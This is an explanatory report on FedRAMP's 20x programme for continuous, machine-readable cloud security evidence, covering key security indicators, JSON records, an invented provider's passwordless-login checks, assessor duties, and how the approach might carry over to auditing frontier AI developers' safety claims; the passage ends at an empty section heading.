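# Continuous machine-readable evidence for auditing frontier AI developers: what FedRAMP 20x offers over point-in-time assessment

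## Cloud certification, AI developers and the problem of evidence that goes out of date

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is the US government's programme for certifying the security of cloud services used by federal agencies, such as email, databases, office software and, lately, AI chatbots. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set it up in 2011, and it became law in December 2022 (Baxtresser, Jefcoat and colleagues, 2025, *GSA Announces Initiative to Revamp FedRAMP*). For most of its history, FedRAMP certified a service based on a long written description and a yearly examination. Since 2025 it has been building another path, called 20x, in which the provider checks its own running service at short intervals and reports the results as structured data.

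The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish descriptions of how they keep their systems safe, and outsiders would like to check them. Like the written security plan, these descriptions go out of date because the systems keep changing. How much of the 20x method would carry over is an open question, and nobody has yet run such a scheme for AI safety.

### What the programme is for

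FedRAMP exists so that many agencies can reuse one examination of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. According to FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers*, its main job is to make sure agencies have the information they need to keep making decisions about services they already use. Each agency still decides for itself and issues its own "authorization to operate". FedRAMP also called its own finding an authorization until May 2026, when it changed the term to "certification". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), attributes the change to confusion between the two authorizations.

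In FedRAMP's early years, a single agency was often a service's only customer, and it acted as "sponsor", overseeing the provider on behalf of the whole government. Once dozens of agencies with different missions shared the same commercial services, reliance on one overseer led to conflict between agencies and delayed new features, according to FedRAMP's *RFC-0016 Collaborative Continuous Monitoring Standard*. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as having been in crisis by late 2024, when final approvals took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

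### What a Rev5 package contains, and how often anyone renews it

The older path is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a fairly specific requirement, such as disabling the accounts of people who leave or keeping audit logs for a set time.

FedRAMP's *What's in an Authorization Package* lists the documents in the package. The largest is the system security plan, which has seventeen appendices. In it, the provider defines the boundary of its service and describes the controls that protect it. An independent assessor, an outside organisation that examines the provider's evidence, adds a test plan and a report of its findings. A "plan of action and milestones" lists the open weaknesses and the intended repairs. The package also includes a signed letter from an agency.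 Providers submitted all this in formats such as Microsoft Word and Excel.

Rev5 did require monitoring between the yearly assessments. Under FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025), the provider scans operating systems, web applications and databases for known vulnerabilities at least once a month, and uploads an updated inventory and list of weaknesses each month. The scanner's findings must be in a structured format such as JSON or XML, with an identifier that ties each finding to an item in the inventory. The provider must also show that nobody has altered the scanner's settings since the assessor approved them. Machine-readable evidence is therefore older than 20x, but it covered little of the security plan. A vulnerability scanner is good at finding outdated software with known flaws, but it will not normally detect that a former engineer can still log in.

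The rest of the evidence is updated on the audit schedule. Each year the assessor tests a core list of controls and any others affected by the provider's changes. Every remaining control must be tested at least once every three years. The provider tests its incident response plan yearly and revises its security plan at least yearly. An agency official reading a Rev5 package could therefore be relying on scan results from last month, a security plan almost a year old and, for some controls, a test almost three years old.

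Meanwhile, the service changes every day. Under the playbook, deploying ordinary code fixes and updating firewall rules count as "routine recurring" changes, which need no agency approval. That is sensible, since no agency wants to approve every patch, but it means the firewall configuration an assessor tested in March may be gone by June without anyone having broken a rule. FedRAMP uses the term "drift" for harmful changes of this kind, which take a system away from the state its owner intended and its assessor examined.

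The programme's designers already knew this. An early government draft, *Proposed Security Assessment & Authorization for U.S. Government Cloud Computing*, called a thorough point-in-time assessment "necessary but not sufficient", since such an assessment describes the system only on the dates it was examined. The remedy then was continuous monitoring. In its official definitions, FedRAMP (2026) now prefers the word "persistently", for activity that repeats in cycles and may have gaps, and says that "continuous" had long been misused in federal policy to mean roughly this.

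FedRAMP's second complaint is that providers treat fixed intervals as targets. If a rule requires an action every 30 days, they aim for every 30 days, even where their commercial service could do it daily. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) gives this as one reason for deleting most of the values it used to prescribe and having providers state their actual practice instead. The reasoning is plausible, but it applies to any minimum, including one set by a newer scheme. FedRAMP may also be harsher on a product it means to retire, though the monthly, yearly and three-yearly intervals are in its own rulebooks.

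Even information as simple as a contact address can go out of date. In 2025, FedRAMP tried to contact providers about an emergency directive from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. FedRAMP (2026) reported that the messages systematically failed to get through because providers had not maintained their inboxes and ticketing systems. A security file can list an address without showing whether anyone still reads the messages sent to it.

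### The move to 20x

The 2022 law required the government to find a way to automate security assessments and reviews. Earlier efforts had mostly automated the writing of documents, and FedRAMP's *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators*, a draft of April 2025, argued that faster paperwork would not satisfy the law. Under 20x, the provider must show that its running service meets a few dozen key security indicators, each a short statement of a security outcome. Two pilots tested this approach, and the first drew 26 complete submissions. The rules for both paths are now in one rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026 (CR26).

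The timetable below draws on four FedRAMP sources: the *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the recap of the second pilot (2026), the launch announcement in *Propelling Change* (2026) and the programme's changelog (2026). The changelog dates the original announcement to 21 March 2025, three days earlier than other accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2025 | The General Services Administration, FedRAMP's parent agency, announces 20x |
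| April to September 2025 | First pilot, for services at the Low level |
| 18 November 2025 to end of March 2026 | Second pilot, for the Moderate level |
| 4 May 2026 | "Authorization" becomes "certification"; classes A to D replace the old levels |
| 24 June 2026 | FedRAMP releases CR26 |
| 3 August 2026 | Applications open for 20x Class A |
| 31 August 2026 | Applications open for 20x Classes B and C |
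| 2 November 2026 | FedRAMP announces the first full 20x Class C certification |
| 1 January 2027 | CR26 becomes mandatory for everyone, Rev5 providers included |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops taking new Rev5 applications |
| Probably no later than 2029 | Existing Rev5 certifications end |

The classes grade how much assurance a service offers. Classes B, C and D correspond to the former Low, Moderate and High levels, which ranked systems by the damage a breach would do. Class A is an entry level, and a provider that holds it has 12 months from its first federal customer to begin moving up (FedRAMP, 2026). Class D is unfinished, and the plan in July was to pilot it in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027.

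FedRAMP 20x keeps the yearly independent assessment and adds evidence from the months in between. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires every provider in Classes B, C and D to be independently assessed at least once a year, and under 20x that assessment must cover all the key security indicators, with no three-year rotation.

### Verification, validation and coverage

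FedRAMP distinguishes verification from validation in that rule set, using a firewall as its example. Suppose a provider's documentation states that firewall rules block unwanted traffic. Verification is checking that the rules are in place as documented, preferably by letting the assessor see how the provider deploys its firewall settings from a single authoritative source. Validation is checking that the traffic is actually blocked, for example from counts of blocked and admitted connections. A rule can be in place but useless if it sits below another rule that already admits everything, or if it names a range of addresses the company no longer uses. The assessor must do both checks at a technical level, reading code where appropriate, and may not rely only on documents and screenshots.

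A third idea, coverage, gets less attention in the official vocabulary but matters just as much. Coverage is the share of the relevant systems or failures that a check can reach. FedRAMP's draft *RFC-0008 Continuous Reporting Standard* would have required providers to report the percentage of their components that security scans covered. Another draft, *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, called for assessors to examine whether a provider's checks included all the resources it had listed. In the firewall example, suppose a network has 40 points of entry and the automatic check tests 36 of them, so coverage is 90 per cent. The check could pass every hour while traffic gets through one of the four untested points, and running it more often would not fix that.

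### A date or a period

In commercial auditing, a SOC 2 report can cover either a single date or a period. An independent accountant writes the report on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a named date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked throughout a period, commonly three to twelve months. FedRAMP accepts a Type II report as a basis for a Class A application.

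Type II is clearly the better evidence, because a company can tidy up for one day far more easily than for six months. But a report on January to June might reach customers in August, and by the following March it would contain nothing about the nine months since June. The accountant will also usually have tested samples, so a control that lapsed for a week in April may have gone unnoticed. CR26 requires fresher evidence from new applicants, whose package must show the service's status as they verified and validated it within the previous seven days (FedRAMP, 2026).

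### What AI developers claim

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Several have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and the safeguards required if a model has them. When developers release a major new model, they usually also publish a system card, which reports the test results and describes the safeguards in place.

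Outsiders want to know whether an AI developer ran the tests it promised, whether its documented safeguards are active on the model customers use, and whether it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) as well as it claims. How much confidence an audit of these claims can justify depends largely on the auditor's access, which a proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels is meant to grade.

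These claims go out of date in different ways. "We ran this test on 20 August and the model scored 31 per cent" stays true, although it matters less once the developer has modified the model. "A filter screens all requests" describes an ongoing condition, so a single configuration change can make it false.

FedRAMP already deals with AI companies, but it certifies the security of their cloud services and of the government data in them, not what their models can do. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that the programme would give priority to conversational AI services for federal workers, and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the priority list the following month. FedRAMP's monitoring playbook for Rev5 lists adding a model to an already approved AI service as an example of an "adaptive" change, one that brings no significant new security risk, provided that no federal data goes to a new service. That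 is reasonable for data security, but for someone worried about what the new model can do, adding it is the change that matters most. CR26 likewise defines a reportable incident by its effect on the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, so the definition does not cover a chatbot giving a stranger good advice on culturing a pathogen.

A claim about a standing condition can become false without anyone lying, as an invented case shows. A developer releases a model on 1 September. Its tests suggest that the model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, so the developer states in the system card that a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise such requests, screens all traffic and blocks the requests it catches. This is true at release. On 22 September, an engineering team opens a second route to the model for customers who submit large batches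 of work overnight. The team copies its settings from a test environment in which the classifier records suspicious requests but does not block them. The system card is now wrong, and nobody edits it.

If the company verifies only that the classifier is installed, the new route passes. Validation would mean sending requests that the classifier should block and checking whether it blocks them, which would expose the fault on the new route at the first attempt. But if the company wrote its test in August, the test covers only the original route. It keeps passing, correctly, for a share of traffic that shrinks as customers move their work to the overnight service. A reader could not detect this gap in coverage from the system card or the test results.

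An outside auditor who examined the system on 1 September and wrote the equivalent of a Type I report would have got everything right. An auditor reporting on the six months to the end of February might well find the fault if the sample included overnight jobs, but would tell the public only in the spring, when the developer may already have replaced the model.

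## How a key security indicator becomes a machine-readable record

Under 20x, the evidence for each key security indicator goes into a JSON file that an agency's software can read. JSON is a plain-text format that labels each piece of data with a field name, such as "date" or "result". The provider first has to decide what to count, where to get the data, how often to check and what qualifies as a pass. FedRAMP makes few of these decisions, so two providers can satisfy the same indicator with quite different evidence.

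### The current indicators

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators in ten themes. Each indicator has a short code and a sentence describing an outcome, and all but one have a list of related controls in the NIST catalogue.

| Theme | Indicators | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity education | 1 | The provider keeps reviewing whether its training works |
| Change management | 4 | The provider logs and monitors changes to the service |
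| Cloud native architecture | 8 | The provider keeps reviewing whether its systems limit network traffic |
| Identity and access management | 6 | The provider disables or secures privileged accounts after suspicious activity |
| Incident response | 3 | The provider searches past incidents for patterns it had missed |
| Monitoring, logging and auditing | 5 | Logs go to a central system that resists tampering |
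| Policy and inventory | 5 | The provider can automatically generate a current inventory |
| Recovery planning | 4 | The provider tests whether it can recover within its own targets |
| Supply chain risk | 2 | The provider automatically monitors outside software for vulnerabilities |
| Service configuration | 8 | The provider automates the replacement of keys and certificates |

The number was 60 until May 2026. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) for the public preview of CR26, most of the cut came from reclassifying ten indicators as ordinary rules. These indicators restated FedRAMP's own procedures, such as keeping a security inbox. FedRAMP also merged four indicators on training into one, and folded the indicator on phishing-resistant login into the one on passwordless login. Guides to the second pilot may give a different total. Amazon Web Services' *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x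 Key Security Indicators* counts 63 because it includes three cross-cutting requirements. The small number can mislead, since more than 150 other rules also apply to providers.

Some indicators apply only at certain levels. FedRAMP requires Class A applicants to address seven of the 46, including the one on passwordless login. Five indicators have both an optional and a binding version. They correspond to the five that FedRAMP's *RFC-0014 Phase Two Key Security Indicators* proposed for the Moderate level only, so they are presumably optional for Class B and binding from Class C upward.

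FedRAMP calls all 46 indicators outcomes, but 35 of them contain the word "persistently" or "persistent", and most of those require the provider to keep reviewing something. A provider could review its incident procedures every month, find them poor each time and still meet the literal wording of the indicator. The usefulness of an indicator therefore depends heavily on what the provider chooses to measure.

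### One indicator, from outcome to daily result

The passwordless indicator, KSI-IAM-APM, is one of the easier ones to measure. Its intended outcome is that users log in with secure passwordless methods where feasible, and otherwise with a strong password plus phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Some second proofs are easy to steal. For example, a fake login page can collect the six-digit code from a text message and pass it to the real site within seconds. A passkey or hardware security key resists this attack because it signs a message tied to the real site's address, so a fake site receives nothing it can reuse.

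Suppose a provider called Larkfield runs a document-sharing service and is applying for Class C. Larkfield and all its figures are invented.

**The measure.** FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, a guidance page with the same title as the rules, advises starting from existing engineering work: how staff produce the outcome, what they already measure, and where the data are. Larkfield must first decide whose logins to count, since "users" could mean its staff, its customers or both. It chooses the people who can log in to the production environment, the computers that run the live service. FedRAMP recommends applying every indicator to every part of the service in scope, so Larkfield will have to justify leaving customers out.

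At Class C, each indicator needs at least two automated methods. Larkfield writes a settings check, which counts the accounts that allow only phishing-resistant login, and a login check, which counts how many of the previous day's successful logins were phishing-resistant. The settings check is closer to verification, and the login check is closer to validation because a login by a weaker method would show up even if the settings should have blocked it.

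Both checks use data from Larkfield's identity provider, the system that stores staff accounts and handles logins. FedRAMP calls this kind of data "deterministic telemetry", meaning reproducible observations taken directly from an authoritative source. The definition excludes anything a generative AI model has inferred or written. Larkfield's engineers could use a language model to help write the query, but not to estimate the number of compliant accounts.

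**The query.** At 2 a.m. each day, a program requests a list of every active account with access to production. It removes two emergency accounts from the list, then counts how many of the rest allow only passkeys or security keys. The program and the engineers who maintain it make up Larkfield's evidence pipeline for the indicator. AWS describes a similar pipeline, in which a timer starts a workflow that collects evidence from several AWS services, including those that record configurations and scan for vulnerabilities.

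The pass rule is that every account on the reduced list must comply. Larkfield's emergency accounts, which are for days when the identity provider has failed, use long passwords kept in a safe. This arrangement is common but does not meet the indicator, so Larkfield has to explain the exception and the resulting risk.

On 2 December, a contractor loses a security key, and the help desk turns on text-message codes so that the contractor can keep working. The next morning's settings check fails because only 409 of 410 accounts comply.

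Larkfield's entry for the indicator might then look like the invented record below. Its field names come from the schema (a formal description of a file's structure) that FedRAMP (2026) released in June, except that one name uses the spelling corrected in July.

```json
{
  "ksiId": "KSI-IAM-APM",
  "ksiImplementation": ["Staff log in to production with a passkey or security key. Two emergency accounts use long passwords kept in a safe."],
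  "ksiValidation": ["Two checks run daily at 02:00 UTC, on account settings and on the previous day's logins."],
  "ksiAssessment": ["The assessor read both queries and re-ran them on 14 October 2026."],
  "ksiTests": ["apm-settings", "apm-logins"],
  "ksiEvidence": [{
    "evidenceType": "Log",
    "evidenceDescription": "Daily results since 1 July 2026",
    "evidenceLocation": "urn:example:apm-daily",
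    "lastUpdated": "2026-12-03"
  }]
}
```

The June schema has no field for a pass rule, a result or a daily figure. The entry therefore points to a second file, in a format of Larkfield's own design, which contains one block for each check on each day:

```json
{
  "date": "2026-12-03",
  "check": "apm-settings",
  "accounts_checked": 410,
  "accounts_compliant": 409,
  "accounts_excluded": 2,
  "pass_rule": "accounts_compliant == accounts_checked",
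  "result": "fail"
}
```

On 3 December, the main entry still lists a passkey or security key as the way staff log in, although one contractor can now use a text message. Nobody would edit the entry for a problem that will probably last a day. Under Rev5, that sentence in the security plan would have been most of what an agency saw, but under 20x the agency can also see the failed check.

### Outcomes without thresholds

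Larkfield set its own pass mark. It could have chosen 95 per cent, in which case the check on 3 December would have passed. FedRAMP mandates no specific numbers in most cases, and its guidance describes the programme as "intentionally vague" about the activities it expects, because they vary so much between services.

FedRAMP has good reasons not to set a single threshold. A company with twelve engineers can move everyone to passkeys in an afternoon, while one with 40,000 staff and old software may need years, so a threshold that challenged the first would be unrealistic for the second. FedRAMP would also rather have providers compete than aim for a minimum, and in its guidance it urges them to show agencies that their measurements are better than their competitors'.

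But that kind of competition requires measurements buyers can compare. Larkfield reports that 99.8 per cent of accounts comply. A rival might report that 99.9 per cent of last month's logins were phishing-resistant, and another might count only administrators and report 100 per cent. The login figure looks better than Larkfield's but could hide a worse problem, because it leaves out old accounts with weak passwords and no recent logins, which are just what an attacker would look for. An agency official would have to read all three definitions to discover that the percentages measure different things.

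The pilot version of FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* stated that the programme would measure providers' performance against its timeframes, compare providers and score them in its public marketplace. Performance against timeframes can be compared because every provider counts in days. FedRAMP could make the indicators partly comparable, without setting any thresholds, by requiring each provider to publish in standard fields what it counted, out of how many, and what it left out. Larkfield's second file already contains these fields, but only because Larkfield chose to include them.

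### What the security decision record contains

The indicator entries are part of the security decision record. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires providers to supply the record both as JSON and in a human-readable format, with a version number, the date and time of the last update, and the source of that update.

For each FedRAMP rule, the provider explains how it follows the rule, or why it does not and what risk that leaves for customers. It adds its own verification and validation, the independent assessor's, and any reply to the assessor's comments. Some rules require further documents. If the provider does not follow a rule, a senior official has to accept the reason.

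For each indicator, the provider also writes short summaries of five things:

1. the measures and their objectives, or the reason for having none and the risk that results;
2. the cycle on which any repeated measure runs;
3. verification that the measures really do demonstrate the indicator;
4. verification that the automation is accurate and sufficient, or that a measure does not need it;
5. validation that the provider produces the measures accurately and that they work as intended.

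The last three items concern the quality of the evidence. Larkfield must explain why counting account settings is a fair test of passwordless login and show that its nightly query counts accounts correctly. The provider therefore has to justify both its security measures and its tests of them in the same record.

A Class C provider must also supply historical metrics for each applicable indicator: a summary of the past 30 days, a summary of up to a year, and all the daily data for up to a year, where available. FedRAMP amended this rule on 8 October 2026 to clarify that the daily data include the status of persistent validation, so an agency should be able to see whether the checks were running. FedRAMP also added a note that new applicants whose service has not yet produced enough history need to have the mechanisms in place and agree to meet the requirement.

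The same amendment relaxed the rule for Class B providers, who previously had to supply the two summaries and now only "should". FedRAMP uses "should" to mean that a provider may depart from a rule for good reason, after weighing the implications and documenting the decision. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) described the release as "typos and convenience only", which understates the removal of a binding duty for Class B providers.

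The daily data are useful because the rule does not specify how to calculate a summary. If the contractor's account was Larkfield's only fault in 30 days, the company could truthfully report either that its settings check passed on 29 of 30 days or that average compliance was 99.99 per cent. With the daily figures, an agency can calculate either number and see that the fault affected one account for one day.

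### How often validation repeats

Under the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, providers had to validate machine-based resources at least every seven days at the Low level and every three days at Moderate. Machine-based resources are those that depend mainly on computers, such as servers, code and cloud services. Providers had to validate all other resources, including employees, policies and procedures, every three months.

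CR26 keeps all three intervals but now lists them in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), not under the heading of key security indicators. They become binding on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. The pilot applied the intervals to validating the indicators, whereas CR26 applies them to verifying and validating "the status" of resources. CR26 still covers the indicators through its definition of vulnerability detection, which includes checking that resources and processes work as intended and as documented, so the change probably makes little difference in practice.

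Together, the rules on automation, metrics and cycles set evidence requirements that vary by class. The entries for Classes A and D in the metrics row come from the text in FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) that applies to all classes.

| Requirement under 20x | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated methods for each indicator | Optional | At least 1, recommended | At least 2, required | At least 4, required |
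| Historical metrics | Optional | 30-day and yearly summaries, recommended | Both summaries and all daily data, required | Well beyond Class C; details to follow from a pilot |
| Cycle for machine-based resources | Monthly, recommended | 7 days, required | 3 days, required | Not yet set |
| Cycle for other resources | None set | 3 months, required | 3 months, required | 3 months, required |

Class C providers must supply daily data where available, but they need to validate machine-based resources only every three days. A provider that does the minimum could therefore have no new validation to report on two days out of three. Larkfield avoids this gap by running its checks every night, which takes almost no extra work once an engineer has written the query.

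For comparison, the same ruleset requires Rev5 providers in Classes C and D to check machine-based resources monthly.

### Indicators that resist automation

In the first edition of the indicators, *2025.05 20x Key Security Indicators* (2025), FedRAMP expected that providers could often derive the evidence automatically from technical configurations. This is true of passwordless login but less true of much else on the list.

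The second pilot allowed for this by requiring automated validation for at least 70 per cent of the indicators, rather than all of them, according to AWS. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, adds that the automated checks had to draw on the production environment and that policy documents alone were not acceptable. There were 60 indicators, so people could validate up to 18 by hand. CR26 instead sets a minimum number of automated methods for every indicator, which comes to at least 92 for a Class C provider to whom all 46 apply.

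AWS sorts the indicators into those that software can validate entirely, those that depend on documents and human review, and those that need both. It counts restricting network traffic as fully automatable, and staff training, executive support and post-incident reports as human processes.

The indicator on executive support, KSI-PIY-RES, requires the provider to keep reviewing and demonstrating its executives' support for its security goals. It is the only one of the 46 for which FedRAMP lists no related NIST control. Larkfield could automatically count the monthly security meetings its chief executive attended, or calculate the share of the security team's funding requests that management approved. Both numbers come from authoritative records, and anyone could reproduce them. But an executive can attend every meeting and still overrule the security team when a product launch is running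 late, and the approval rate will rise if the team learns to ask for less.

The companion indicator, KSI-PIY-RIS, is harder still. It requires the provider to keep reviewing how effective its security investments are. To measure that properly, Larkfield would need to know what would have happened without the spending. If it doubles its security budget and suffers no breach the following year, the spending may have prevented one, or nobody may have attacked. Serious breaches are so rare at a single company that even several years of data might not show which. Easier measures are available, such as whether a new tool shortened the time taken to repair faults, but they cover only part of what the company bought.

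FedRAMP has changed the evidence it expects on these subjects. In the first pilot, a single indicator required dedicated staff and a budget for security, with executive support. At the Low level, FedRAMP accepted written statements about general budget or staffing numbers. For Moderate, it announced in RFC-0014 that it would expect automated evidence that security staff took part in common operations. A provider might show, for example, what share of changes to its login system a security engineer had reviewed. This is better evidence than a written statement because it would expose a company whose security team did no real work. But it doesn't measure how careful the reviews were, so an engineer who approved two hundred changes a day after a few seconds on each would still produce an excellent score.

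The current wording covers whether investments are effective, while the older wording covered whether staff and money existed. Agencies care more about effectiveness, but it is harder for a program to measure. Yet the Class C rule on automated methods makes no exception for these indicators, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on the security decision record, which lets a provider verify that a given measure needs no automation. A provider could perhaps satisfy both rules by automating two rough measures of participation and relying mainly on a human review every three months. The review would then be more useful to an agency than the daily numbers.

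### What the data format can check

A common format saves much retyping. If every provider uses the same field names, an agency can load fifty records into one program and list every entry whose evidence is more than a month old. When a rule has a schema, FedRAMP requires JSON that validates against it. FedRAMP also requires providers to publish their public data in a form that ordinary web applications can use. In July 2026, it added a validator to its website that checks a file's structure in the user's browser (FedRAMP, 2026).

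During the pilots, FedRAMP also published its requirements, definitions and indicators as a JSON file, which it treated as the authoritative version. Compliance software could read a changed indicator from that file without anyone retyping it, but only while the file's structure stayed the same. According to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025), the programme renamed the field "requirements" to "indicators" in November 2025, so software written that October to look for the old name would have needed an update.

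Schellman, a firm that carries out FedRAMP assessments, has found that the documentation format is what slows many providers down in the move to 20x. The material that used to go into the security plan is now split between a package overview and the security decision record, and both have to be in JSON.

NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is an older format for security documents. It provides standard structures for a catalogue of controls, a profile that selects some of them, and a security plan that describes how a system meets those controls. Shared identifiers connect these documents, so software can trace a statement in a plan to the requirement it answers. The working document *FedRAMP Rules and Validation Logic* (2021) discusses how to write FedRAMP's rules for OSCAL security plans as automatic tests. CR26 uses FedRAMP's own, lighter schemas, so a provider that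 keeps its records in OSCAL has to convert them.

RegScale, another software vendor, describes loading FedRAMP's indicators and converting them to an OSCAL catalogue in under an hour. Its AI agents then completed attestations against the indicators in under 15 minutes, and the software generated a security plan with one click. The whole exercise took less than 90 minutes, which shows that formatting is a small part of the work. If the agents were generative models, their attestations could not count as deterministic telemetry under FedRAMP's definitions, and someone would still have to query the running service.

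FedRAMP's June schema enforces little. Most fields in an indicator entry are free text, and the permitted types of evidence include "Screenshot", even though assessors may not rely on screenshots alone. At the top level, the schema requires only a link to the package overview and the list of FedRAMP rules, so a file with no indicators would be valid. An empty indicator entry would also pass, because the list of its required fields sits one level too deep, under a name that standard validators ignore. FedRAMP corrected several schema problems in July and may have fixed these since.

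The bigger problem, which even a much stricter schema would not fix, is that a validator compares a file with a template and never examines the service. Suppose that in January Larkfield buys a smaller company and connects that company's build server to production. The server has 15 local accounts that use ordinary passwords and do not appear in Larkfield's identity provider. The nightly query therefore misses them, finds 410 compliant accounts and reports a pass. The entry's claim that staff log in to production with a passkey or security key is now false for 15 accounts, but the file is still valid.

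A broken pipeline can produce the same effect. If the query's permission to read the account list expires, the query may return an empty list. Larkfield's pass rule would still be met, because the number of accounts checked and the number compliant would both be zero. A careful engineer would make the check fail if the number of accounts suddenly drops, but most engineers add this condition only after the problem has occurred once.

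Neither error involves intent to deceive. FedRAMP holds the provider responsible for the accuracy and completeness of everything in its package, including material from outside advisers and tools. It also treats an outdated statement in the security decision record as a vulnerability, which the provider must detect and correct like any other. But to find the 15 accounts, someone has to compare the identity provider's list with the accounts on each server.

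## What the independent assessor checks, and what follows a failed check

At Larkfield, the independent assessor would make that comparison. FedRAMP 20x keeps the yearly independent assessment of every indicator for Classes B, C and D, and adds repeated checks by the provider itself. The assessor therefore has to check whether Larkfield's staff log in with security keys, and also whether the nightly count would show it if they stopped.

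### Testing the evidence pipeline

Schellman's *FedRAMP 20x Updates* (2026) explains that Rev5 gave assessors a catalogue of controls, each tied to a particular interview, test or examination. An assessor checking logins might read the access policy, pick 25 accounts out of 410 and ask to see their settings. Once a program checks all 410 every night, checking 25 by hand adds little, and the assessor learns more by examining the program. Under CR26, FedRAMP still allows representative samples, but the provider must document and explain its use of them.

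In the rules for the second pilot, FedRAMP required assessors to examine the effectiveness, completeness and integrity of the automated and manual processes that validate the indicators. Assessors also had to examine how much of the service those processes cover. FedRAMP did not define effectiveness, completeness or integrity. Larkfield's settings check can illustrate a reasonable reading of all four criteria.

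| Property | What the assessor asks | A fault the settings check could have |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Would the check fail if the service were insecure? | An empty account list counts as a pass |
| Completeness | Does the process use all of its data? | The identity provider sends 200 accounts per page, and the query reads only the first page |
| Integrity | Could someone alter the data, the code or the result? | An engineer can edit the results file before agencies see it |
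| Coverage | Does the check reach every resource in the service? | The identity provider has no record of the build server's 15 local accounts |

Coverage is probably the hardest of these to test, because the pilot rule measures it against the provider's own list of resources. If Larkfield never added the build server to the list, its checks could cover everything listed and still miss the 15 accounts. The assessor needs a second source to compare with the list, such as the hosting company's bill, which shows every machine Larkfield pays for.

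CR26 replaced the pilot's list with two shorter duties, verification and validation. Much of the detail is now in guidance, where FedRAMP advises assessors to trace important validations from end to end. They start with the resources in scope and the data source, follow the data through the code, the thresholds and any human decisions, and finish with the provider's response to a failure and the wording of the final report. FedRAMP warns assessors, "Do not stop at the dashboard," because a green status can hide missing accounts or a manual step that nobody performed.

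The guidance also distinguishes a sound process that reports a security problem from an unsound process that gives an unreliable answer. Larkfield's failed check on 3 December, when 409 of 410 accounts complied, came from a sound process, while its passes after the build server joined the network came from an unsound one. An assessor who only counted failures would mistake the unsound process for the better one.

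Under CR26, the assessor should read the underlying code for both duties where appropriate. Larkfield's query might be forty lines long, and a careful reader would notice that an empty list passes. The assessor should also test whether the check runs as often as the provider claims and gives the same result from the same facts. Code is not always available, because many providers buy compliance software from other companies. FedRAMP advises extra scrutiny of opaque tools. The assessor can test such a tool by creating a dummy account that accepts text-message codes and seeing whether the next check fails.

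FedRAMP has weakened its rule on screenshots. During the pilot, it prohibited assessors from relying on screenshots, configuration dumps or other static output, except when judging the process that produced them. CR26 only has a note telling assessors not to "simply review documentation or screenshots". The concern behind both is that a screenshot of an account's settings shows one account at one moment, and the assessor usually cannot tell who chose the account.

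The pilot rules required the assessor to combine quantitative and expert qualitative assessment and to record which applied to what. In its CR26 guidance, FedRAMP recommends that assessors measure where measurement answers the question, and talk with engineers about design choices, limits and ways the system could fail. The assessor should then test what the engineers say. For example, if they say that nobody uses Larkfield's emergency accounts except in a crisis, the assessor can check the login records for those accounts. The pilot rules also barred assessors from treating the existence of a procedure document as sufficient proof that staff follow it.

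The depth of these checks is still a matter of judgement. Assessors in the second pilot told FedRAMP that they were unclear how much depth and coverage their testing needed.

### The yearly assessment and the final decision

FedRAMP requires a new applicant for Class B, C or D to have completed an independent assessment within the previous three months. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, an assessor may review what has changed since then instead of starting again. The yearly assessment cycle begins after certification. Each assessment also covers every applicable FedRAMP rule, though FedRAMP expects most of these extra checks to be quick. Class A providers only have to meet the assessment requirements of the outside framework they relied on, such as SOC 2.

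A fault in the pipeline itself can go undetected for months between annual assessments. Larkfield's assessor re-ran the queries in October, and the build server arrived in January. If nobody at Larkfield notices the problem, an outsider may not examine the query for another nine months, by which time the company will have published some 270 daily passes. Agencies get fresh data every day on the 410 accounts, but the outside evidence that the query counts the right accounts still dates from October.

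During the pilot, assessors were not allowed to recommend for or against authorization. The CR26 ruleset on assessments does not repeat that prohibition, but FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that assessors no longer make overall recommendations in a "Program Certification", the route on which FedRAMP itself carries out the official assessment. Every 20x certification takes that route. When an agency sponsors a Rev5 service under the older process, its officials still mostly rely on the assessor for a complete recommendation, and they may also ask for screenshots and the traditional reports.

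The change has a legal basis. FedRAMP's founding memorandum of 2011 called for independent third-party assessments, which is why the assessors were long known as 3PAOs. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, the 2022 law made FedRAMP itself responsible for assessment but lets it use independent services to analyse and attest to a provider's materials.

Assessors now write a short summary of their process and findings for each indicator and rule, plus an overall summary that includes failures and disputes. The provider puts these summaries in its security decision record and package overview. It may change their formatting but not their meaning, and the assessor must check that the meaning is unchanged. FedRAMP also expects the assessor to take part in FedRAMP's review and explain any concerns. The summaries take more work to read than a one-line verdict, but an agency that cares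 mainly about login security can go straight to that finding.

### Who pays the assessor

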